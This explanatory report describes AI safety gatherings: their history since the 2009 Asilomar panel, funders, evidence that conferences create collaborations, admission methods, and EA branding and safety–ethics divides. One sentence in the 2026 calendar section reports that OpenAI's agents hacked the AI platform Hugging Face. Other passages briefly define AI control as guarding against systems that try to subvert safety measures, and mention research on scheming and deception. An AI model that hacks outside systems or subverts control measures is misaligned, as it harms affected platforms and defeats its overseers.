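# How AI safety conferences, workshops and summits connect researchers, funders and companies

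## What AI safety gatherings are and how the field came to hold them

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially very capable ones. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make those systems pursue what their developers or users intend. People in the field work at frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind), non-profit research groups, universities and, since 2023, government institutes. They meet at conferences, workshops, retreats and summits, all of which this section calls gatherings. Most organisers see their events as field-building, which means adding people, money, institutions and shared knowledge to a research field, as distinct from doing the research.

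### A small field with disputed borders

Dedicated AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 worked in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Both totals are rough because they exclude academics who work on safety outside these organisations and probably overcount safety staff at some broad institutes. In the Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) gave only a rough estimate for the AI companies, saying that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

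A second measure is the number of safety papers at leading AI conferences. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten such conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, with the steepest rise between 2023 and 2024. Silva used a narrow definition of safety, similar to the one in frontier companies' risk policies, which covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. This definition leaves discrimination and surveillance to the neighbouring field of AI ethics. Silva criticises that division, arguing that it ignores racial harm. The division does separate the two communities, since only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences in the sample.

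In Silva's count, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers. Scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk and AI control together made up 28 papers in six years, two of them on control. AI control is the study of techniques that limit the security risks from an AI system even if the system tries to subvert them, and it has had its own conference since 2025. Silva reads the low numbers as neglect of the catastrophes that the field warns about. It seems at least as likely that people who work on these subjects publish and argue about them elsewhere.

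### Why the field came to rely on meetings

Modern alignment research started outside the universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago and whose writing drew in many of today's researchers. Some established academics, including Nick Bostrom at Oxford and Stuart Russell at Berkeley, took up the subject, but until quite recently most of their colleagues dismissed it as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, a professor in Montreal. American federal agencies had little interest in funding it. Cost later became another barrier for universities. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised processors and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department has.

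AI safety researchers had their closest colleagues at other institutions, and the usual ways of sharing research worked badly for them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers a very long time in this field. Companies also tightened their control over publication from around 2022. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching drafts for unflattering implications.

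People who cannot publish a finding can sometimes still discuss it at a meeting, usually under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule also covers speakers' affiliations, so an attendee cannot write even that "someone at OpenAI" held a view. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reports in *The Curve Bends You* that the conference The Curve made the rule its default for the first time in autumn 2026, because AI had become serious business in both Washington and San Francisco.

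Hiring is another reason to meet. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that he has to vet unknown applicants from scratch, and that the process is much easier with someone he already knows. Gatherings are one of the few places where newcomers can meet the people who might hire them. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, provided many of these gatherings, since its donors and conferences supported much of the early work on AI safety.

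Outside meetings, researchers argue on LessWrong, an online forum that many of them treat as a substitute for journals, and post papers without waiting for review. Transformer describes funders, company staff and non-profit researchers who share offices and houses within a few cities and are sometimes in relationships with each other, which leads to groupthink and at least the appearance of conflicts of interest. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, so this criticism runs against its interest, if anything.) Gatherings can bring new people into this circle or make it more closed, depending on whom the organisers admit.

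### The kinds of gathering

The oldest kind of AI safety gathering is the closed meeting. Organisers invite a few dozen people by name, often hoping to produce a joint statement or report. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, held one at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 2009.

Research workshops have a narrower subject and a programme of technical talks. ControlConf, which met in Berkeley on 18 and 19 April 2026, dealt only with AI control. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, lists it among its meetings in *Past Events*, alongside the more general Alignment Workshops.

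At a networking conference, the talks matter less than meeting people. Attendees book short meetings between two people, called one-on-ones, usually in advance through an app. Some conferences also include an unconference, in which attendees propose and schedule the sessions themselves. EA Global, the conference series of the Centre for Effective Altruism, relies largely on one-on-ones, and the Centre uses surveys to count "connections", meaning people whom an attendee met at the event and now feels comfortable asking for a favour.

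The Curve, held in autumn 2026, was a more political gathering whose purpose had changed over the years. According to thezvi, the first edition set people worried about AI against people who wanted to speed it up, with debates and a tabletop exercise. The second brought together people from San Francisco and Washington. By the third, many employees of AI companies were themselves alarmed.

Government summits bring together ministers, company executives and a smaller number of researchers. The first was at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023.

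Workshops aimed at companies are newer and often focus on deep tech, meaning companies whose products depend on hard scientific or engineering work, such as chips, secure hardware or cryptography. On 17 May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, ran a workshop in San Francisco on infrastructure for secure and verifiable AI. According to *Past Events*, they invited researchers, builders and funders from machine learning, hardware security, cryptography and computer security, and wanted them to identify promising technical approaches and start joint projects. The workshop was co-located with IEEE S&P, a major computer security conference. Co-located events are smaller meetings held in the same city just before, during or after a larger one to draw on its attendees.

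Some gatherings fit none of these descriptions. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports on a Sunday picnic held by Dony Christie, a community organiser, in a park he chose because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. He hoped that employees of the two companies might meet there and work out a deal. About two dozen people came during the afternoon, from start-ups, large technology firms, non-profits and protest groups. They agreed that the issue was urgent but disagreed about nearly everything else.

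### From Asilomar to the calendar of 2026

In the 2000s, people who worried about very capable AI mostly met separately from people who built AI systems. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, ran a public conference called the Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012. Its theme was the "singularity", the idea that machines able to improve themselves would bring sudden and radical change. AI researchers' unease about the public interest in this idea was part of the background to the 2009 AAAI meeting.

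Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, convened that study in 2008. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes three subgroups, which worked on long-term concerns and control, shorter-term challenges, and ethics and law. The participants talked by email and telephone for several months and met in person only at the end. The chairs picked Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own research, but the AI panel saw no comparable emergency in a field whose progress disappointed many of its scientists.

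The panel's members were generally sceptical that machines would design ever more intelligent machines or that there would be a large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on long-term concerns proposed telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were. The panel still wanted more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems, which is close to what safety researchers do now. It also warned that malicious software might one day learn and reason about its victims.

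In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the warnings in 2009 came from outside the profession and struck the panel as alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly, he says, because machine perception, such as computer vision, had begun to work. If he is right, technical progress moved opinion more than any meeting did. A gathering's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. By that measure, the panel probably had little influence on how seriously AI researchers took the risk.

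The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, held the next two landmark meetings, both of them closed. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, the first was in Puerto Rico on 2–5 January 2015, and the second was at Asilomar again on 5–8 January 2017.

Regular workshops began in 2023 with the first Alignment Workshop, held in San Francisco that February. *Past Events* lists two meetings for 2023, three for 2024, six for 2025 and five for 2026 up to early July, not counting a weekly seminar. Governments held summits over the same period, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026.

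The FAR.AI programme for 2026 is only one organiser's, but it gives an idea of how specialised the calendar has become.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Gathering | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 March | London | Alignment Workshop | Researchers and leaders in AI safety |
| 30–31 March | Washington, DC | Technical Innovations for AI Policy | Policymakers and technical experts |
| 18–19 April | Berkeley | ControlConf | Researchers on AI control |
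| 17 May | San Francisco | Assurance and Verification of AI Development | Hardware, security and cryptography specialists, builders, funders |
| 6 July | Seoul | Alignment Workshop | Academic and industry researchers |

The Curve and the San Francisco picnic followed in the autumn, after OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned. Marketplace reports that such conversations had gone on in the Bay Area for years before the wider public heard of them. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, usually takes place in December, and FAR.AI held Alignment Workshops just before it in 2023 and 2025.

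### Who pays

Governments pay for their own summits. Philanthropy pays for many of the other gatherings, often by supporting the organisation that runs them. FAR.AI is a typical case. In 2025 it obtained commitments of over $30 million, for research as well as field-building, from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

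Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of these donors. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and it was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking put its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The "over $1 billion" that Coefficient Giving (2026) reports for 2025 covers all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. Coefficient gives no separate figure for gatherings in any of these totals.

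The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives the best overview of the other donors, though it relies largely on best guesses from public information. It puts Coefficient's 2025 funding at $400 million, a figure calculated differently from Coefficient's own. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, was next with $60 million. Based on the sum of the bulletin's table, which includes some double counting, Coefficient supplied roughly 70% of the money in 2025 and would supply somewhat more than half in 2026.

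According to the bulletin, Coefficient Giving's grants usually come out of its own staff's research rather than from applications, and the funder says staff time is the main limit on what it can do. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for an institute he is setting up. Where that conversation took place is not public, but when a funder works this way, it is very useful to attend the same gatherings as its staff.

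The bulletin forecasts that part of the new money, $250 million in 2026, will come from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. Organisers who have relied on grants from a few private donors may soon have to decide whether to accept money tied to a company whose models their guests study.

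## What a gathering can be expected to do

An organiser first has to decide what an event is for, because the guest list, length and programme all depend on it. Organisers of most AI safety events reason in similar ways. They expect attendees to meet colleagues, coordinate their projects, learn about careers and problems they had not considered, and leave more motivated and clearer about what to do next. Attendees would then put more hours and money into AI safety and do better work. Over the years, the field would become more united, more credible to outsiders and better at advocacy.

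Researchers have tested only part of this chain, and mostly in other sciences. The best evidence is on whether attending a meeting leads to collaborations, and there is some evidence on whether those collaborations lead to publications. Organisers rely largely on surveys of EA conference attendees for evidence about careers and motivation. None of the experiments described here measured coordination between organisations or credibility with governments.

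It is hard to test whether conferences lead researchers to work together, because people who already intend to work together often go to the same conferences. Simply comparing attendees with people who stayed at home would attribute papers to the conference that its attendees would have written anyway. In a convincing study, who meets whom must depend on something unrelated to the researchers' plans, such as a lottery or a storm.

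Such studies are fairly recent. In *Temporary colocation and collaborative discovery* (2019), a study of the Gordon Research Conferences in the natural sciences, Chai and Freeman pointed out that earlier work had focused on people who are near each other for a long time and had largely neglected short meetings. Their sample covered over 1,200 attendees of 15 conferences, according to ESSEC Knowledge's *Make the Most of Your Time (and Money)*. Daniel Abrams, an applied mathematician who has since studied several series of meetings, now thinks there is strong evidence that scientific conferences produce new collaborations. He says in Northwestern University's *Study reveals why in-person conferences still matter in a virtual world* (2025) that he once wondered whether conferences had any value beyond tourism.

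### A conference that did not happen

In 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting less than 48 hours before it was due to start, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The storm had nothing to do with who planned to write with whom, so the cancellation shows what a conference contributes. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2018) uses data on 17,467 academics in a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how outcomes changed for people affected by the cancellation with how they changed for people who attended a rival political science conference that took place as usual.

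The cancellation made an academic 16% less likely to write an article with another attendee. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports that the academics due to attend published 548 joint papers, 76 fewer than the 624 expected. The meeting usually drew about 3,000 people, so this is roughly one lost paper for every 40 attendees. Academics at distant institutions who worked on closely related subjects lost the most.

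This is the most useful of the studies for judging an ordinary large conference, because nobody had designed the event to produce teams. It doesn't show how much research was lost in total, since an academic who missed a possible co-author may have written the paper alone or with a nearby colleague. Campos and her co-authors also found that teams of conference attendees tended to publish more successfully, especially when the teams were new or their members worked in different places. This is only an association, and better researchers may simply go to more conferences.

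### Sharing a room for 90 minutes

In early 2012 Harvard Medical School offered up to $800,000 in small grants for new uses of medical imaging. Applicants had to attend one of three evening symposia. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* describes an experiment that Boudreau, Brady and colleagues ran with the school at these symposia. They randomly assigned 402 participants to breakout rooms of about 30 to 40 people. In each room, half of the participants stood beside posters of their research ideas for 45 minutes while the others walked round, and then they swapped. Applications were due a few weeks later.

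Among pairs who attended on the same evening, 0.28% of those in the same room applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of those in different rooms, an increase of 75%. That estimate is imprecise, with a reported confidence interval of 4% to 112%, and it was statistically significant at the 5% or only the 10% level depending on the model. It also rests on only nineteen same-room pairs who applied together in the whole experiment, about eight more than the eleven the researchers would have expected if the rooms had made no difference.

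Nearly all of the effect came from pairs who worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology or cancer. Sharing a room raised their rate of joint applications from 0.35% to 0.94%, while the effect on other pairs was indistinguishable from zero. Earlier co-authorship was by far the strongest predictor of a joint application, with an association about a hundred times as large as the effect of sharing a room. Grant reviewers gave similar scores to applications from same-room and different-room pairs, so the new partnerships were apparently no better or worse than the others. Boudreau and his co-authors note that such events also take researchers' time, and they draw no conclusion about whether the events make science more productive.

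In *Engineering serendipity*, a second team (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) followed the same participants for much longer, examining their publications from 2013 to 2018. The team used electronic badges that had recorded who stood face to face at the symposia. The badges worked for 306 people, giving 15,817 pairs. Pairs whose fields partly overlapped wrote an estimated 1.2 more papers together if they had shared their ideas at the event. Pairs from the same field wrote an estimated 0.98 fewer if they had done so. The direction of these results is more reliable than their size, because only 1.9% of the pairs, about 300, had partly overlapping fields.

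The two studies support different choices about whom to put together. The best matches were people in the same clinical area when measured by grant applications a few weeks later, but people with some common ground and some differences when measured by papers over six years. People from the same field who had talked at the symposium cited each other less than pairs from more distant fields who had not talked, by a factor of 2.8 to 6.7. Lane and her co-authors interpret this as competition, since researchers who discover that a colleague is doing nearly the same work have a reason not to draw attention to that colleague's work.

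### Small groups and the time people spend in them

Meetings designed to produce teams have the largest effects. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement (RCSA), an American funder, holds three-day meetings called Scialogs for about 50 early-career scientists and ten senior ones. The organisers assign participants to sessions of three or four people and to larger ones of eight to ten. On the last day the scientists form their own teams and submit proposals, and RCSA funds five to eight of them.

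Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of social interaction*, analysed the first meeting in each of four Scialog series. They measured interaction by dividing the length of each session by the number of people in it, so half an hour in a group of three counts the same as an hour and a half in a group of nine. Pairs who went on to write a proposal together had 63% more interaction by this measure than pairs who did not, equivalent to about 15 extra minutes in a group of four.

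To check whether the sessions had caused the collaborations, the team generated 2,500 alternative schedules for one of the meetings. In more than 99% of them, the eventual collaborators would have spent less time together than they did. The team then looked at 984 pairs who had not known each other before. Those who shared a small session had about a 15% chance of writing a proposal together, compared with 1.7% for pairs who did not share one but would have under another schedule. Sharing a session therefore made a joint proposal 8.7 times as likely.

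This figure looks somewhat better than it is, for two reasons. Three of the six authors worked for RCSA, which has an interest in showing that its meetings work. The study also counts pairs of collaborators. *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021), an earlier version of the study, explains that any two members of a proposal team count as collaborators, so one team of four adds six pairs.

A 15% chance is still far above the 0.28% at Harvard. The design of the events probably explains more of the difference than the scientists do. Scialog participants talked in groups of three or four, in rooms where almost everyone was looking for a team, and wrote their proposals before they went home. The Harvard participants had 90 minutes in a room of 30 or 40 people, then went back to hospitals full of colleagues they already knew. In two-thirds of the Harvard applications, only one of the applicants had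 attended a symposium.

Zajdela and her co-authors also proposed a model of how a collaboration starts, borrowed from chemistry. In its simplest form, the probability *P* that two people will collaborate changes over time as follows:

dP/dt = S × (I/Imax) × (1 − P) − W × P × (1 − I/Imax)

Here *I* is how intensely the two people are interacting at that moment, Imax is the highest possible intensity, and *S* and *W* set how fast the probability grows during contact and fades afterwards. In this version, the probability eventually falls back to zero. The team's preferred version adds memory, so that if two people interact intensely enough for long enough, they cross a threshold and the probability stays high after the conversation ends. This version fitted the data better than seven alternatives at all four meetings, though the margin was small at one. If it is right, one long conversation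 in a small group may achieve more than several brief introductions whose effects fade.

*Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (Zajdela and Landry, 2026) extends the analysis to teams of three. It compares 52 trios who submitted a proposal together with 113,908 possible trios who did not. Half an hour with all three people in the same small group was associated with 22 times higher odds of a joint proposal. If only one pair within the trio had spent that time together, the odds were 2.4 times higher. However, in their model, three people who never shared a session had roughly a 1 in 20,000 chance of forming a team, so even the 22-fold increase brings it only to about 1 in 900. The trio analysis also lacks the test against alternative schedules, and Zajdela and Landry do not claim that it shows causation.

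### Why meeting in person helps

Boudreau and his co-authors attribute their result to search costs, the effort of finding out who would make a good partner. A publication list leaves out much of what matters, such as what someone wants to work on next, whether they have time, and whether they are pleasant to work with. After the Harvard symposia, every participant received a booklet with everyone's poster and contact details, and Harvard also had a searchable website of its researchers. People in different rooms therefore had nearly the same written information as people in the same room, but they still formed fewer partnerships.

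Only people who shared a room were more likely to submit joint applications. Just attending on the same evening had no detectable effect, even though everyone could mingle during the break. At the Scialogs, the small sessions mattered more than the larger ones. This is a reason for organisers to replace some lectures with conversations, and to decide some of the groups in advance, since people left to themselves are likely to talk to those they already know.

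The evidence on trust is weaker. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* studies scientists who served together on panels that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. They cited each other more for up to ten years afterwards, and the effect grew with the number of times they met. One meeting should be nearly enough to make people aware of each other's work, so the growth suggests that familiarity matters too. Citations may have dropped at Harvard, rather than risen, because the researchers there were competing for the same grants, whereas panel members were judging other people's applications.

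Sociologists have long made a similar argument. *Scientific conferences, socialization, and the Covid-19 pandemic* (Collins, Leonard-Clarke and Mason-Wilkes, 2023) contrasts two views of how scientists communicate. A video call can easily replace a conference if scientists only exchange information, but a conference is much harder to replace if they also learn how a community thinks and whom it takes seriously.

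### How far the findings apply to AI safety

Many people in AI safety already know each other's views well from LessWrong and other online discussions. This should weaken the effect of a gathering, since the 8.7-fold increase at the Scialogs applies only to strangers. The written information in the Harvard booklet did not remove the benefit of meeting, which suggests some benefit would remain here too, but reading a stranger's poster is very different from arguing with someone online for three years. Established researchers probably gain less from another conference than the Scialog figures suggest, though newcomers may gain about as much as those figures suggest.

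The pandemic gave some indication of which relationships need personal contact. *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers’ career prospects* reports that about 58% of the early-career researchers surveyed said the pandemic had harmed their ability to find collaborators. Respondents reported less harm to existing collaborations, but the difference was small, and these are impressions from people whose working lives had changed in many other ways.

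How much people gain from a gathering also depends on where they work. In political science, the people who lost most from the cancelled conference were specialists in the same subject at distant institutions. An AI safety researcher who is the only one in her department is in much the same position, unlike one who shares an office building in Berkeley or London with others in the field. On this evidence, a travel grant for the isolated researcher would probably do more good than a free ticket for the other.

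Harvard and RCSA both offered grants, with a deadline during the event or soon after it. Nobody knows how much of the effect would remain without the grants. An organiser who wants similar results should probably offer grants with a similar deadline, for example by asking a funder to set aside a few small ones for teams that form at the event. RCSA could do this easily because it was both the organiser and the funder.

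The time it takes to see results is a more serious difficulty. Lane and her co-authors counted papers over six years, and many AI safety researchers expect AI to change enormously in less time. For them, a collaboration that starts within weeks is more useful than one that would eventually have been better. They may therefore be right to favour partners in their own specialism, despite the longer-term findings, as long as they and their partners are not competing for the same result.

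All of these studies measured joint papers, joint proposals or citations. There is no particular reason to expect the same gathering design to produce recruits, a shared research agenda or a change in government policy.

### Giving an event one goal

Experienced organisers have objected to events that try to serve several purposes at once. A large conference proposed for 2025 would have brought together people from AI safety, AI security and AI ethics, along with the policymakers all three groups try to influence. It would have left out most other staff of frontier AI companies, to keep lobbyists from taking up the policymakers' time. Organisers who read the draft proposal said the event should either build bridges between the three communities or influence policymakers. Some thought private meetings with a small, trusted group would work better for policymakers than a big conference. Others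 worried about past hostility between the safety and ethics communities. The proposal's author largely agreed with these criticisms.

*The Future of Scientific Conferencing*, from the behavioural and social sciences office (OBSSR) of the US government's health research agency, gives milder advice. It recommends choosing a format to suit the audience and objectives, and putting the key goals first when objectives conflict. This seems closer to the evidence. The Harvard symposia explained a grant programme, introduced doctors to new imaging technology and helped people find partners, all in one evening. Those goals were compatible because they needed the same guests. A larger meeting can also combine purposes to some extent. *Catalyzing collaboration through intentional design* (Bennett and Xiao, 2026) describes a three-day conference on biomedical modelling, with over 200 participants, where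 talks alternated with exercises in forming teams. More than ten teams formed, although there is no way of knowing how many would have formed anyway.

A gathering with several goals runs into problems when they call for different people or different rules. Policymakers who are new to the subject need an introduction that would bore specialists, and a discussion meant to reach the press cannot also be confidential. An organiser with two such goals will usually do better to hold two events, perhaps on consecutive days in the same city.

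The table matches the most common purposes to formats. Only the second row has experimental support. The others rest on organisers' experience and on what they have tried so far.

| Purpose | Suitable format | What to arrange | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting newcomers | A one-day event for 50 to 150 people from one city, or an online conference | Introductory talks, career advice and help with booking one-on-ones; little or no travel funding | Organisers' experience and attendee surveys |
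| Matching collaborators | A workshop of two or three days for about 50 to 70 people, or small sessions within a larger conference | Assigned groups of three or four who do not know each other and whose interests partly overlap; small grants with an early deadline | Experiments and natural experiments in other sciences |
| Agreeing on a research agenda | A closed meeting of a few dozen invited people | Months of preparation in subgroups, a draft to argue over and confidentiality | Individual cases, such as the 2009 Asilomar panel |
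| Reaching governments | A private meeting with a small, trusted group, or an event beside a government summit | Short introductions for non-specialists and one clear request | Organisers' experience |
| Reaching companies | A technical workshop beside an industry or academic conference that the companies' engineers already attend | A specific engineering problem, and people with the authority to start a joint project | Organisers' experience |

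## Whom to admit

Organisers can invite people by name, choose among applicants, or let anyone register until the places run out. The experiments on scientific meetings didn't test different ways of choosing attendees, so a comparison has to rest on organisers' experience and on how each method works.

| Method | Candour | Newcomers | Legitimacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | High, because the organiser can vouch for everyone | Few, unless the organiser sets places aside | Low among people left out | Little paperwork, but the organiser needs wide contacts and may have to pay for guests' travel |
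| Selective application | Moderate | Those who hear of the event and can explain their plans | Higher if the criteria are public | Staff time to read applications |
| Open registration | Low, because any remark may become public | Most | Highest, because the organiser turns nobody away | No selection work, but more places for people who gain little |

The Chatham House Rule has no legal force. It works at small meetings largely because the organiser knows everyone present and can stop inviting anyone who breaks it. At an open event, sensible speakers assume that a journalist or competitor is listening.

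An invitation list also gives the organiser control over the mix of guests. *Reflections on The Curve 2025*, by someone who helped to run one of the conference's rooms, describes a carefully chosen crowd of policy and technical people. Most talks were either about what AI systems could do, for the policy people, or about how complicated policy is, for the technical people. The writer made many contacts they would never have met otherwise. This is one favourable account from a helper, but open registration would be unlikely to produce that balance.

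When an event is by invitation, organisers invite people they know. In a field where many funders, employers and researchers already know each other, the guest list tends to reproduce the existing circle and its opinions. The 2009 AAAI panel, for example, largely dismissed warnings from outside the profession. An organiser can reduce the problem by asking each guest to nominate someone the organiser has never met.

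The Centre for Effective Altruism selects EA Global attendees from applications. Its *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team* advises people who wonder whether they are worth the expense to apply anyway, because admission means the Centre is willing to pay for their attendance. The three EA Globals of 2024 had 2,870 attendees in total. The Centre used one application form for all three and let people pick the event that suited their work, so accurate event descriptions helped sort the applicants. Organisers can learn from a form what an applicant wants from the event, which they can't learn from a list of names. But forms also favour people who can describe their plans in the field's vocabulary, so a student who has spent a year in an EA group may write a better application than a security engineer with twenty years' experience.

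The Technical AI Safety Conference in Oxford is closer to open registration. According to *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026*, the event on 14 May 2026 was free and lasted one day, and the organisers hoped to welcome back everyone from the previous two years, along with other researchers. Their sponsor was MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers and so has an interest in an event that newcomers can easily enter. However, people can easily register for a free event and then not attend. For a similar reason, the Centre wanted nearly everyone at EA Global in 2024 to pay something, so that they would feel some commitment to the event.

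The best admission method also depends on whom the field lacks. In 2023, Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre, surveyed AI safety experts on which groups the field most needed more of. Information security experts ranked first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. Senior people rarely apply to conferences outside their field, so organisers will probably have to invite them personally. Applications suit students better, because students are numerous and hard to identify from outside.

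### Meeting under the EA name or a separate one

AI safety's early dependence on EA conferences and donors became awkward in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's best-known donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Around the same time, concern about AI spread to many people who had no interest in EA.

In March 2023 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, convened a working group on whether the movement should recruit people to EA or directly to its separate causes. The members came from Open Philanthropy, the Centre, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. They met twice and then answered an anonymous survey. All eight agreed that at least one of the Centre's three yearly conferences should become a conference on AI risk or existential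 risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe). Their average answer was 7.9 on a scale where 5 was neutral and 10 was very strong agreement. They mainly wanted to try the change as an experiment, and they agreed less on whether it should be permanent. Three would have had the Centre run only conferences on specific causes, but the other five disagreed, and nobody wanted to abolish EA Global.

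The Centre tried the idea in February 2024. It devoted its San Francisco Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks, chiefly AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, but kept the name EA Global. Its staff thought a new brand was too much work for a trial. They also doubted that a conference on catastrophic risks in general would attract many people who would not already come to an EA Global. They were more hopeful about a conference on AI safety alone, but they were not AI experts and would have needed a partner organisation with authority in the field.

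According to the Centre's *Review of EA Global*, 820 people attended and 184 answered the survey. Of the respondents, 37% found the event more valuable than a standard EA Global, 34% about as valuable and 9% less valuable. The remaining 20% had never been to one. Respondents reported about nine new connections each, slightly fewer than the average for 2023, although they held more one-on-ones. They were also slightly more likely to recommend the event.

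About 90% of respondents thought they would probably have come to an ordinary EA Global as well, and around half were at least 90% sure of it. The new theme apparently suited the usual attendees but didn't bring in many others. The trial provides almost no evidence about the EA brand, because the event kept its name and anyone put off by the brand wasn't there to fill in the survey.

The Centre then decided against another EA Global on catastrophic risks. In August 2024 its new chief executive wrote in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* that EA is bigger than any one cause and "is not AI safety". The Centre's later progress report, *Building sustainable momentum*, describes this as the first major strategic decision of his tenure and lists growing the EA community as a goal for 2025 and 2026. The Centre still runs a small, separate summit for leaders in existential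 risk.

There are good arguments for a separate name. People who don't want to identify with EA can attend without seeming to join a movement, and people who are just curious about AI are more likely to find an event with AI in its title. One of the organisers of Zurich AI Safety Day, which drew more than 200 people, adds that a local AI conference can attract politicians and company researchers who would never look at an EA calendar. The EA name can also do harm. When the Centre considered holding an EA Global in Washington, some people who worked in the city feared it would draw unwanted attention to them, partly because EA had a bad reputation in some political circles. Separate events also help EA's other causes, which AI has been crowding out. One animal advocate described EA Global as several barely related conferences in the same building.

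The Centre, however, has experienced staff, an application system and a large pool of attendees, which a new organisation would take years to build. Some effective altruists value the mixture of causes for its own sake and saw the 2024 conference as a betrayal of it. Others think AI safety benefits from effective altruism's habits, such as asking which problem matters most before choosing one to work on.

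Most of the experts surveyed by Justen and her co-authors thought that EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute to AI safety should usually drop the brand. Most also thought engaging with EA tended to improve people's work on AI safety, although some said it could steer promising researchers towards abstract or unproductive questions. Only 19 of the 54 people who received the survey replied, and the Centre had chosen whom to ask. Experts who think EA makes the work worse are probably under-represented, which makes the majority for dropping the brand more striking.

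These two opinions are compatible, because a gathering can keep the useful habits without having "EA" in its name. The name helps students who came to AI through an EA group, who can tell from it that they will meet people like themselves. It does nothing for a chip engineer and may deter a government official. An organiser who is unsure could randomly split a mailing list in half, send each half the same invitation under a different name, and compare the replies. This cheap experiment would answer the question that the 2024 conference left open.

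### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

The second dispute is over whether to admit AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as bias. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), describe two reasons the fields stay separate. Critics of AI safety argue that speculation about unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people AI systems already harm. Critics of AI ethics reply that demands for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

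Roytburg and Miller want AI ethics and AI safety researchers to work together, and they point to problems that both fields already study. Ethics researchers ask for transparent systems, which is close to the aim of interpretability research in AI safety. They also want someone to be accountable for a system's decisions, while safety researchers work on scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems too capable to check directly. Roytburg and Miller also argue that the split misleads governments, because each field's advice leaves out half of the risks.

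To measure the split, they collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at four machine learning conferences, five language-processing venues and three conferences on ethics, fairness or trustworthy systems. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these papers, 44.6% matched only safety keywords and counted as pure safety, 45.9% matched only ethics keywords and counted as pure ethics, and 9.5% matched both and counted as mixed.

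They then labelled each author based on that author's papers and mapped who had written with whom, using only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of co-author ties are between authors in the same camp. According to their summary, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. They also found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

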